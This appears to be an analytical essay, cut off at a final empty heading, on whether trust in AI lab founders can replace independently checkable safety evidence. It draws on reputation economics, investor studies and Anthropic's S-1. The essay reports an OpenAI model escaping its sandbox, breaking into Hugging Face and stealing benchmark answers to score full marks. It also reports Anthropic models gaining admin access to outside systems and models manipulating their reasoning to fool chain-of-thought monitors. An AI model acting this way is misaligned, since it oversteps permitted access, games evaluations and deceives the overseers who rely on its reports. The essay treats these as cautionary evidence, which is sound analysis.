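# Founder Reputation as a Substitute for Verifiable Safety Assurance at Frontier AI Labs

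## Personal trust and verifiable assurance

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them, and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026). Investors, employees and governments have to judge whether these companies work safely. They can rely on their opinion of the leaders or on evidence that people outside the company can check, and most use both. The balance matters because trust in a founder can replace a check that would otherwise be made.

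In June 2023, at a technology summit in San Francisco, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang told Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that he had an incredible amount of power and asked why anyone should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied, as Analytics India Magazine later recounted. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* adds his reasons, which were that he held no shares with extra votes, that the board could fire him, and that people should not trust one company, let alone one person. He also wanted "external audits and safety tests" for developers of models above a high capability threshold. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported from the same event that he owned no stake in the company, a choice he had first made to keep a majority of the board independent of it. The board did fire him that November, but he soon returned.

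Altman returned to the subject on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference. "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing," he said, according to Martin (2026) in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*. He gave as reasons that it was the right thing and that the company felt the magnitude of its task. A day later, in *Sam Altman says trust me*, the industry critic Marcus (2026) compared this statement with the 2023 reply and thought Altman had been closer to right in 2023.

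The context of his remarks softens the contrast somewhat. TMTPost's *Altman 对话 Benioff*, a Chinese account of the conversation, reports that Altman objected to labs that will behave responsibly only if their rivals do, and asked for safety commitments without conditions. Constantin (2026), in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*, reported that he also said the public was right to fear that a few AI companies could gain too much power. According to 赵, in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, he credited the safety of air travel to accident reporting, experience and federal oversight. So he had hardly given up on outside checks, but the reason he offered for trust had changed from a power that other people held over him in 2023 to his company's motives in 2026, which no outsider can inspect.

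### People, companies and documents

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Elon Musk was instrumental in founding it and gave it significant early money, as Fortune (2024) recounted. Musk, whose own lab is xAI, later sued Altman. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, left to found the startup Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, later founded Thinking Machines Lab. Dario Amodei, also formerly of OpenAI, is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and is the only one of the six who never held a senior position at OpenAI.

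A company's board of directors oversees the company and appoints and dismisses its chief executive. Directors usually answer to shareholders, but OpenAI's board in 2023 did not. OpenAI's charter declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, as Fortune (2023) explained when the board used its powers. OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations (PBCs), and *AI progress and responsibility* (Albertson, 2026) refers to them as OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic PBC. A PBC may earn profits for its shareholders, but its directors must also weigh a public purpose named in its charter. An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. It lists risk factors, which commonly include the loss of a founder if the company relies heavily on that person.

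### The terms

Founder reputation is what outsiders believe about a founder's or chief executive's honesty, competence and motives, based on past conduct and public statements. These beliefs may well be correct. Verifiable assurance is evidence about safety that a competent outsider can check without trusting the company or its leaders. A test that other people can repeat counts as verifiable assurance, but a chief executive's description of a test that nobody else has seen does not, even if the chief executive is truthful.

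An audit is one way to produce such evidence. Someone outside the company examines its claims against a stated standard, with access to the underlying records. The examiner needs the standard to offer more than an opinion, and needs the access to avoid depending on whatever the company chooses to hand over. Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test labs' models or review their safety practices, sometimes work under conditions close to those of an audit and sometimes under conditions that fall well short.

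Substitution happens when people trust a person instead of making a check they could have made. An investor who admires a founder and also reads the evaluator's report is adding trust to evidence. If she never asks for the report because she admires the founder, she is substituting trust for evidence. It matters who is trusting, since a large investor or a government can demand access that a member of the public cannot.

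Key-person risk is the harm an organisation would suffer, or the assurance it would lose, if a particular individual left or changed. Investors mostly worry about harm, such as losing deals, staff or a sense of direction. For safety, the lost assurance can matter more, because outsiders would lose their reason for thinking a lab safe when its founder left, even if the lab carried on exactly as before. They would also lose it if a chief executive stayed but changed his mind about safety.

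### Honesty, competence and the power to keep a promise

"Can he be trusted?" combines questions that have different answers, and one of them is whether the person tells the truth. An extract from *The New Yorker* in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* describes memos in which Sutskever worried about putting the technology in the hands of someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". The board later said it dismissed Altman because he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it, as quoted in Fortune (2023). Whether or not that was fair, it bears on the check Altman had named in his "You shouldn't" answer, which was the board's power to fire him. A board needs to know what is going on to decide whether to use that power, and much of what directors know comes from the chief executive.

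A truthful person can also be wrong. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company was evaluating it. It entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and took the answers to the benchmark it was working on. Altman called this the worst accident in OpenAI's history. By TMTPost's account, he also admitted that his team had never taught the model that an instruction to get the highest score did not permit it to escape, hack or steal. His admission was frank, but trusting him beforehand would have made no one safer, because he could hardly have warned people of a problem his own staff had missed.

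Competence is also specific to a task. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that AI suffers from "a crisis of trust" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He thought that "actually curing cancer" would fix this and that advertising would not. A cure would be strong evidence that Anthropic can do biology, but weak evidence that it can control its next model. Amodei does not rely on results alone, since in the same post he supported a body like FINRA, the organisation that US securities brokers fund to police themselves under federal supervision.

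Founders also need the power to keep their promises, which outsiders tend to forget because it depends so little on character. Investors, for example, can object. In June 2023, Altman said OpenAI would not go public soon because, on the way to superintelligence, it would probably make decisions that public investors "would view very strangely" (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). By August 2026, Ma was describing both OpenAI and Anthropic as heading for initial public offerings. Altman may be as sincere as he was in 2023, but if OpenAI goes public, he would have to persuade more people before making such decisions.

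Competition can make a founder's safety promises harder to keep. Amodei's September 2026 essay called for slower progress on the most powerful models, but Umoh pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits he proposed depend on the whole industry coordinating. At Dreamforce, Altman went further, saying that firms unable to keep safety well ahead of capabilities would "slow down or stop". Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) notes that OpenAI has paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. A short pause shows that Altman can order one, but it is much weaker evidence that he would order one long enough for a competitor to take the lead.

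A statement in an interview also does little to bind a chief executive's successors. Altman told Axios in September 2026 that he "suspect[s] that from here on" the pace will depend on progress in alignment and safety. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* treats this as a promise to release models more slowly than their capabilities would allow. But Altman was making a forecast, so he could speed up without breaking his word, and a new chief executive would have made no commitment at all.

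### Why people fall back on the person

Much of the evidence is secret. Labs have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since full details of a model's weaknesses would help competitors and attackers as well as inspectors, but it leaves outsiders with little choice except to trust the labs. "Take our word for it," Altman told Axios (2026) at the start of September, speaking of much more capable models still to come. Within a week, OpenAI backed up the claim about capability by announcing that an unreleased model had solved a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Even people who distrust OpenAI can run a proof through a checker, but they have no comparable way to test the claim that the same model is under control.

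The evidence is also technical enough to trouble specialists. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out for signs of bad behaviour. According to TMTPost, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded in September 2026 that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, which weakens the method. In the Hugging Face episode, the model got full marks, so anyone who saw only the score would have missed the break-in and thought the work excellent. Nearly everyone feels able to judge a person they meet, but few investors or legislators feel able to judge evidence like this.

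Test results also go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was offering the public in July 2026, had given way to GPT-6 Astra by early September, and within days the company was reporting results from an internal model stronger than Astra. By then, a careful study of the July model would have described a product the company had already moved past. People can carry their opinion of Altman over from one model to the next without any new evidence, which makes personal trust convenient but is also a good reason to be wary of it.

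### The substitution test

A practical way to find out how much of an assurance depends on personal trust is to ask what evidence of safety an outsider would still have if the founder left tomorrow. Evidence counts only if the outsider could use it without asking the new management to vouch for it. If evidence is missing, the next question is whether anyone could have checked what the founder vouched for. If so, trust in the founder was a substitute for checking. If no method of checking existed, trust was all that was available, and the useful response is to develop one.

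A lab's chief executive might say in an interview that its new model gives no useful help to an untrained person trying to grow a dangerous virus. She may be right, but outsiders would have only her statement. They would not know what the lab tested, how often, or what would have counted as useful help. If she resigned, her successor could truthfully say that he never made the claim.

Now suppose Harbour publishes a test in which its model gave usable help on three of 400 questions written by virologists. The paper gives the scoring rules and the exact version of the model tested. This evidence still stands if the chief executive resigns. Other scientists can criticise the method and try their own questions on the public model, though Harbour may have to withhold the original questions because they could help someone cause harm. But much of the trust has only shifted from the chief executive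 to her staff, because outsiders still have to believe that Harbour chose hard questions, reported every run, and sells the same version it tested.

An auditor with access can replace most of the need to trust the chief executive. The auditor works to a standard set in advance, writes new questions, and tests the model with its safeguards on and off. The auditor also reads the logs of runs that Harbour never published and confirms that the version on sale is the one examined. The finding still stands if the chief executive leaves, because it didn't depend on her. Outsiders do have to trust the auditor's skill and independence, and this requires less trust only if somebody can check the auditor too.

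An audit can largely replace trust in a leader's honesty, and some of the trust in her competence, about a particular model on a particular date. It cannot show that she will be able to keep a promise about what Harbour does next year, because a successor could refuse the auditor access unless a contract or law requires it. The same problem applies to a real proposal from September 2026. Amodei called for labs to give independent evaluators standing access close to that of an ordinary employee, and said Anthropic would begin without waiting for others. Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours, according to TMTPost. Evaluators with that access could supply evidence that would outlast either man's tenure, but on the day of the announcements outsiders had only the two chief executives' word that the evaluators would get it.

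## When a reputation gives a reason to behave safely

Outsiders can put more weight on Amodei's and Altman's promises to admit evaluators if the two men would lose something by breaking them. Economists often treat a good reputation as a bond, a deposit that a person forfeits by misbehaving. A trusted lab leader benefits every year from easier fundraising, willing recruits and patient regulators. If people catch her cutting corners on safety, she loses those benefits, so even a leader without scruples can have a reason to be careful.

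### The size of the bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a reputation gives a firm enough reason to keep its promises. In their model, buyers can judge quality only after paying, no court enforces sellers' promises, and managers care about wealth but place no value on honesty. If a firm cheats one customer, all the others know by the next period and never trust it again.

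In Klein and Leffler's model, firms cheat whenever prices are fully competitive. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, which leaves an honest firm with no extra profit to lose. A firm stays honest only if customers pay a premium and its future premiums, valued in today's money, exceed the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money". By their reasoning, a firm's fame doesn't guarantee its honesty unless being trusted is also profitable.

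The same reasoning applies to the leader of a lab, with an allowance for the chance that nobody finds out. Let R be the yearly value to her of being trusted, G the one-off gain from cutting safety, and p the chance that outsiders discover it. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she puts on next year compared with this one. If she keeps their trust, next year's benefit is worth δR to her today, the following year's is worth δ²R, and so on. The series adds up to δR/(1−δ), which is the value of the bond. Cutting corners costs her that sum with probability p, so a purely selfish leader stays careful as long as

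G ≤ p · δR/(1−δ)

Suppose that trust is worth 10 a year to her and that cutting safety would bring in 30.

| Weight on next year (δ) | Value of the bond | Lowest chance of detection that deters her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 190 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 30 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 15 | none is high enough |

At δ = 0.9 the bond is worth 90, which gives her enough reason to behave safely if outsiders would catch her at least one time in three. At δ = 0.6 it is worth 15, so she gains by behaving unsafely even if they are certain to catch her.

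In Tirole (1993), *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the weight on the future reflects both a person's patience and the chance that they will still be around. A weight of 0.6, which corresponds to an interest rate of 67%, therefore doesn't require extreme impatience. If a founder values next year at 0.95 of this one but has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year, her effective δ is 0.76 and her bond is worth about 32 instead of 190. The bond then deters her only if detection is almost certain.

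The formula also assumes that she cuts the corner only once. In Tirole's model, a first offence makes the next one more tempting, because each further offence adds less to the risk of exposure. In his simplest case it adds nothing, and anyone who has cheated once carries on. A leader then stays honest only if she gains less from each year's cheating than p · δR, which is at most 9.5 for the values in the table. If she would keep her job on worse terms after exposure, as people in Tirole's model do, she could profit by skipping a safety test that costs 10 a year, even if exposure were certain.

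### Careful leaders and their imitators

Klein and Leffler noticed that their mechanism fails if everyone knows when a firm will close. The firm will cheat in its last period because it has no future sales to lose. Buyers expect this and stay away, so the firm has no future sales to lose in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The game theorist Reinhard Selten had found the same problem with a chain store that faces a new rival in one town after another. Fighting a rival is less profitable than sharing the town, so the chain will share the last town, and therefore the one before it, and so on back to the first. Fighting early rivals shouldn't deter later ones.

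Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, avoid this problem by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain enjoys a fight. An ordinary chain then fights early on to pass for that kind, and rivals leave it alone until near the end. If a rival would stay out whenever it faced at least an even chance of a fight, even a one-in-a-thousand suspicion keeps rivals away as long as more than ten towns remain. But the chain must care enough about the future. When an undisturbed town is worth twice the cost of a fight, a chain that puts a weight of less than one third on the next round gives in to its first challenger.

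Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by assuming that rivals suspect the firm may follow a fixed rule. They concluded that reputations need uncertainty about motives and repeated dealings in which people can observe past conduct. A reputation is worth more to its owner the more often she can use it and the more she cares about the future, and it loses value as the end of those dealings approaches.

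If the argument carries over from toughness to care, a few leaders who would never compromise on safety may be enough to make others imitate them, and labs do behave safely while the imitation lasts. But outsiders can't tell from this behavior which kind of leader a lab has. In the early rounds of Kreps and Wilson's model, the rivals' estimate of the chain's character does not change, because both kinds of chain would act alike. The two kinds begin to act differently near the end, and with AI that may be when the models are most dangerous.

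Kreps and Wilson admitted that the chain's reputation is so powerful in their model because a single surrender destroys it for good. A leader whom the public forgives after every lapse has less to fear. They also suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by cleverly choosing the initial doubt. On how to choose it, they wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". The chain's rivals in the model also see every past move, while outsiders have only imperfect evidence of what a frontier lab does. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, later proved that when observers have only imperfect evidence, a player cannot indefinitely keep up a reputation for conduct that would not be credible if everyone knew the player's motives.

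### Reputations that people share

A lab is also a group, and its chief executive does not run the tests herself. Tirole gives the example of a car buyer who does not know which worker built the car. The worker has a reason to do the job well only if the company can spot poor work and fire people for it, and if the job is worth keeping. By the same logic, a famous founder's reputation does little to stop an engineer from skipping a check unless somebody inside the lab would notice.

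In Tirole's model, a single episode of misconduct can, under some conditions, leave a group distrusted forever. Newcomers are distrusted from the start, gain little from being honest, and so behave as badly as people expect. The published version, Tirole (1996), describes them as suffering from an "original sin of their elders" and sets out when a group can recover. The public may come to judge AI companies as a group too. If people cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one, a lab that causes an accident bears only part of the reputational damage, and careful labs lose trust because of others' mistakes.

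### What a race does to the bond

Amodei worried about competition long before he had a company of his own. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that in 2017, when he worked on safety at OpenAI, he told a podcast he feared an arms race in which companies would let safety slide. Page Hedley, whom he hired that year as a policy and ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of labs to prevent such a race. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. This is only Hedley's recollection of an argument, but it is consistent with how a race affects the inequality.

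A race raises G, because a shortcut may now decide which lab wins. If G is 100 instead of 30, a bond of 90 does not deter the shortcut even when detection is certain. A race also lowers δ, because a leader who expects to lose has little future to protect. If she thinks people will care whether her lab is trustworthy for only three more years, those years are worth about 24 to her today at δ = 0.9, which is less than the original gain of 30.

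The extreme case is a prize so large that the winner no longer needs anyone's trust, such as an AI system that makes its owner independent of investors and customers. If everyone knew when that system would arrive, the unravelling Klein and Leffler describe would follow. Uncertainty about the date helps, since they found that premiums can still keep firms honest when nobody knows which period will be the last. Leaders who speak confidently about when such systems will arrive therefore weaken their own reputational incentive to behave safely.

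By contrast, Klein and Leffler point out that a firm expecting its sales to grow needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more to lose later. If the value of trust started at 10 and rose by 50% a year, the bond at δ = 0.6 would be worth 60 instead of 15, and a 50% chance of detection would be enough. No company grows that fast forever, but a fast-growing lab may have a stronger reason to protect its reputation than the simple formula suggests.

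### What a clean record proves

People who know little about a lab's methods may judge its safety by its record, but even ten releases without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a lab is safe. If every release carried the same independent risk π, the chance of ten clean releases would be (1−π)¹⁰. The upper limit on π with 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the general formula for n trials as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten releases, the limit is about 26% per release. To rule out a risk of 1% by the same standard, the lab would need 299 releases without a catastrophe.

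Carter and Woolson warned researchers running small medical trials not to call a treatment harmless just because it had not yet hurt anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered surgeons a shortcut for more than 30 cases, dividing three by the number of operations. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in trials, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* includes a warning that it can make some side effects look more common than they are.

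The risk may be far below the 26% upper limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using everything known beforehand instead of relying on the upper limit. "It is better to be candid than conservative," they write. An investor might think it equally likely that a lab's risk of catastrophe is 1% or 10% per release. Ten clean releases would happen about 90% of the time at the lower risk and 35% of the time at the higher one, so the record should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 72%. She should still think there is a 28% chance that the risk is 10% per release.

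Even this is generous, because it assumes the risk stays constant even though each new model is more capable than the last. How hard anyone looked for harms also matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of zero harms to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

Carelessness is also hard to detect when only rare disasters reveal it. Suppose cutting corners raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 5%, and only a catastrophe would expose the corner-cutting. A careful leader could also lose her reputation through bad luck, so the p that matters is the extra 4%. The expected loss is 4% of a bond worth 90, or 3.6, which is far too little to outweigh a gain of 30. Near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in happen more often than disasters, so they are better evidence if labs report them.

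### Harm, error and succession

A leader can lose no more than she has, while the harm from a frontier model could be thousands of times larger. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and lowers the risk of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost the public 10,000 and the leader her bond of 90, the precaution is worth 100 to the public but only 0.9 to her. She will skip it unless she cares about other people or the law makes her pay. Her reputation may therefore be enough to stop her from cheating but still leave her far less careful than the public would want.

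The risk of losing a reputation influences choices, but it doesn't directly prevent honest errors. OpenAI's staff, for example, never chose to let a model break into Hugging Face. A leader with a lot to lose has more reason to look for dangers that nobody has spotted, but also more reason to keep quiet about any she finds, because her yearly benefit depends on outsiders believing that she is careful. If the public punishes every admission of a mistake, it may hear about fewer mistakes.

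A successor inherits the company's brand, and so has some reputation to lose, but doesn't inherit the founder's promises or personal standing. The reputational incentive to behave safely also weakens before the handover, because a founder who plans to leave has fewer years left to benefit from being trusted.

### The case for relying on reputation

Klein and Leffler assumed that managers have no regard for honesty so that they could isolate the effect of markets. But some leaders would be ashamed to endanger people, and they will stay careful even when the inequality fails. Outsiders would then be better protected than the formula implies.

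Reputation also covers conduct that nobody thought to put in a contract or a test. Klein and Leffler considered their mechanism most realistic for qualities that are hard to measure, like the taste of a hamburger. Much of safety at a lab is also hard to measure. Someone has to decide whether an odd result deserves another week of work, or how seriously to take a worried engineer, and no evaluator can list every such decision in advance. A leader who wants to protect her reputation has to consider anything that people might later call careless.

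Reputational pressure is also cheap and quick. Customers can leave a company without proving anything in court, and Klein and Leffler suggest that the threat of losing repeat business may be the cheapest way of "guaranteeing the guarantee". Speed matters a lot because an AI model can be out of date before a regulator finishes writing rules for it.

Finally, people sometimes reveal their motives by making sacrifices that someone without those motives would not make. Economists call such acts costly signals. Klein and Leffler apply a related idea to advertising and luxurious shopfronts. A firm cannot get that money back, so customers can infer that it expects to earn enough from their continued trust to make cheating unwise. The spending is evidence of how much the firm has to lose, whatever its character, whereas a founder who gives away equity, or an employee who gives it up to speak freely,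 offers evidence about character.

Alexander emphasizes early conduct. Amodei was already debating whether superintelligent AI might destroy humanity in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology. He gave up little by talking, so the episode is a weak signal of commitment, but he also had no AI company to promote. Alexander uses it effectively against people who call the labs' warnings a marketing trick. It is weaker evidence about how Amodei will act now that he has a company to lose. Sincere fear can even make a race worse, because a leader who believes her rivals are reckless will see a larger gain in beating them.

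### Adding detection

Outsiders can change p more easily than any other quantity in the inequality. Suppose they would discover a cut corner one time in ten. At δ = 0.9 the leader's expected loss is 9, so she takes the gain of 30. If a competent and independent auditor raises the chance of discovery to one in two, her expected loss becomes 45 and she has a reason to be careful. The auditor need not impose a penalty, because customers, staff and investors do that when they read the findings. An audit therefore strengthens the incentive to protect a good reputation and gives outsiders better evidence for judging whether that reputation is deserved.

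If the bond is too small, even certain detection will not make honesty the better choice. At δ = 0.6, a leader who is certain to be caught loses only 15, and she would need to face a further penalty of at least 15, from a contract or a regulator, before she did better by being honest. Klein and Leffler preferred enforceable contracts wherever a third party can measure quality cheaply. Where contracts are expensive and cheating is very profitable in the short run, they thought minimum standards set by government might work better. A lab close to winning a race could easily be such a case.

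## What investors look at when they fund an AI lab

Investors are better placed than most outsiders to demand evidence of safety, because a founder who wants their money has a reason to answer their questions. The clearest examples of what investors rely on are labs that raised billions before they had anything to sell, because their investors had little to judge except the people.

### Two labs with famous founders

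Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. That September, investors including Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz put in $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 they and others had added $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, although SSI had no product or revenue.

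Sutskever's reputation and the new approach he said his team was taking attracted investors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*. Even investors had seen little of the research, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. CTech's *Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32B* suggested that the whole operation could be called "a $2 billion wager on one man".

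SSI promised on its website to advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ..." (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*). Investors could not tell from this promise whether safety was ahead. Press accounts of the funding do not mention investors asking for a safety test, though some may have asked in private.

In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI after gaining access to its confidential research, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), which cites press reports that the stake was worth $5 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs, beginning with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped set off the current wave of AI. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest. SSI had mostly used Google's chips, and the deal gave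 it enough Nvidia hardware to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Nvidia's investment is therefore weaker evidence about the research than the same sum from an investor with nothing to sell to SSI. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI's first product might be close.

Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it launched a product. According to 董 in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, much of the interest came from Murati's standing in the industry, since she had led work on ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E. The company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. In the company's own benchmark results, Inkling trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI and some Chinese models. Its design drew on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

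None of this seems to have deterred investors. In September, Thinking Machines Lab was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the round at $5 billion to $6 billion. In November, after a third of the team had left, Стаценко reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that the company was still preparing a round at a $40 billion valuation. Investors may be paying more for Murati than for her team, although the valuation may also reflect higher prices for all AI companies.

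Thinking Machines Lab did give outsiders something to check when it released its model Inkling. *Inkling* (2026) includes a section on safety and links to a model card, which describes the model and its tests. The company also published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download Inkling and test it without asking Murati. That evidence would still be available if she left, whereas SSI's promise depends heavily on Sutskever. Publishing weights also creates a safety risk, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

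### How much the team usually matters

These two labs are extreme cases, but early investors commonly give the most weight to the people behind a start-up. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) tested this in *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, an experiment on AngelList, a website where start-ups look for funding. In the summer of 2013, they sent nearly 17,000 emails about 21 start-ups to about 4,500 investors. Each email randomly showed or hid information about the founding team, the company's traction (such as its sales or growth in users) and its existing backers. Because the information was randomized, the researchers could separate its effect from the quality of the start-up.

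Information about the team raised the share of investors who clicked to learn more by about 2.2 percentage points, from a base of roughly 16%. Information about traction and existing backers had no clear effect on the average investor. Experienced investors responded only to information about the team, while inexperienced ones also responded to the other information, so the interest in founders doesn't seem to come from inexperience. However, clicking shows much less commitment than investing, and the emails mentioned a team only if its background was impressive.

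*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and Strebulaev, 2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms about their actual investments. The management team was an important factor for 95% of the firms and the most important one for 47%. Another 37% put the business first (its model, product, market or industry). The team came first for 53% of early-stage investors but only 39% of late-stage ones, who can usually see customers and accounts. SSI's backers paid a late-stage price, though they had even less to evaluate than many early-stage investors do.

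Before investing, the venture capital firms in the survey spent an average of 118 hours on each deal and called about ten references. But reference calls mostly collect other people's opinions of the founder. They make the investor's trust better informed without giving her anything she could check herself.

### Skill is weaker evidence of safety

Sutskever's record is good evidence that he can build a powerful model. Suppose one in 20 new labs will build one, and a record like his is ten times as common among founders who succeed as among those who fail. His record then raises the estimated chance of success from 5% to about 34%, which could justify a high price by itself.

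A founder's record of breakthroughs is much weaker evidence about safety than about research ability, because careless people make breakthroughs too. If an investor starts with a 50% chance that a lab will be careful, and such records are 1.2 times as common among careful founders as among careless ones, her confidence rises only to 55%. Some of Sutskever's other actions bear more directly on safety. He co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems aligned with human values, and he helped to remove Altman, though he regretted it within days. These are signs of what he cares about, but nobody yet has a record of controlling a machine much smarter than people.

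The founder's record could even increase the danger to the public. With the numbers above, and treating skill and care as independent, the chance that a lab is both careless and successful rises from 2.5% to about 16% once the investor learns of his record. She is right to trust him slightly more and to value his company much more highly, but the risk to the public is about six times as high because he is so much more likely to succeed.

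### Why investors may not pay for safety checks

An investor who wants only a good return may sensibly decline to pay for a safety check that the public would want. Suppose an audit costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a disaster by one in 10,000. The disaster would destroy a lab worth $32 billion and cost everyone else $1 trillion. The audit is worth $100 million to the public but only $3.2 million to the shareholders. An investor who put in $500 million at that valuation owns about 1.6% of the lab, so her share of the benefit is $50,000.

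An investor may worry that a founder with plenty of other offers will turn her away if she demands an audit. If she pays for one, the other investors benefit without paying. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy has more reason to care about safety, because a disaster would damage its other holdings, but it would still bear only a small part of the harm.

The risk of human extinction barely affects an AI company's share price. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question jokingly, with parody risk factors for an AI company. In purely financial terms, investors have no reason to price in extinction, since bonds and cash would be as worthless as AI shares if everyone died. A high share price is therefore no evidence that investors think extinction is unlikely.

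Investors care about safety problems that would cost the company money, including lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Before Anthropic's share sale, some were expected to ask how slower model releases would affect its finances or valuation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic计划将IPO推迟至11月，上市估值约2万亿美元* (2026). Existing investors thought the effect would be small because current models would keep bringing in revenue. One thought taking a position on safety early could help the company handle problems later. Amodei's warnings dominated the conversation at a dinner Anthropic held in San Francisco that month, so its backers were paying attention to the subject.

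### What Anthropic told buyers

Members of the public can't ask for a private look at a lab's research the way Nvidia did, but the law requires a company that sells them shares to publish information. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. According to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that Anthropic's risk factors took up 93 pages and those of SpaceX, xAI's parent, took up 38.

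Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people at the company share this concern. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage that work or introduce flaws into later models. The models have also become better at hiding their aims, and the company's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Anthropic also says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Insurers often inspect what they insure because they pay for failures, but investors may not be able to rely on that check here.

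Some of the disclosures concern past events. Four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then reached someone's personal information. The company found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), it also delayed the initial training of a new model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft. Anthropic told buyers that such precautions could slow its revenue growth. The delay is better evidence of its priorities than a general statement that it cares about safety, because Anthropic lost time against its competitors.

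Mills called the filing "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and noted that it mentions existential risk only briefly. Both could be right, since a company can write at length about risk while saying little about the worst one. Length is also weak evidence of candour. A warning in the risk factors helps protect a company if investors later sue, so its lawyers have good reason to include every danger they can think of.

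Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He proposed a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harms to everyone else. Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation give him an argument for such a statement, but the securities rules were written for investors.

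### What the law checks

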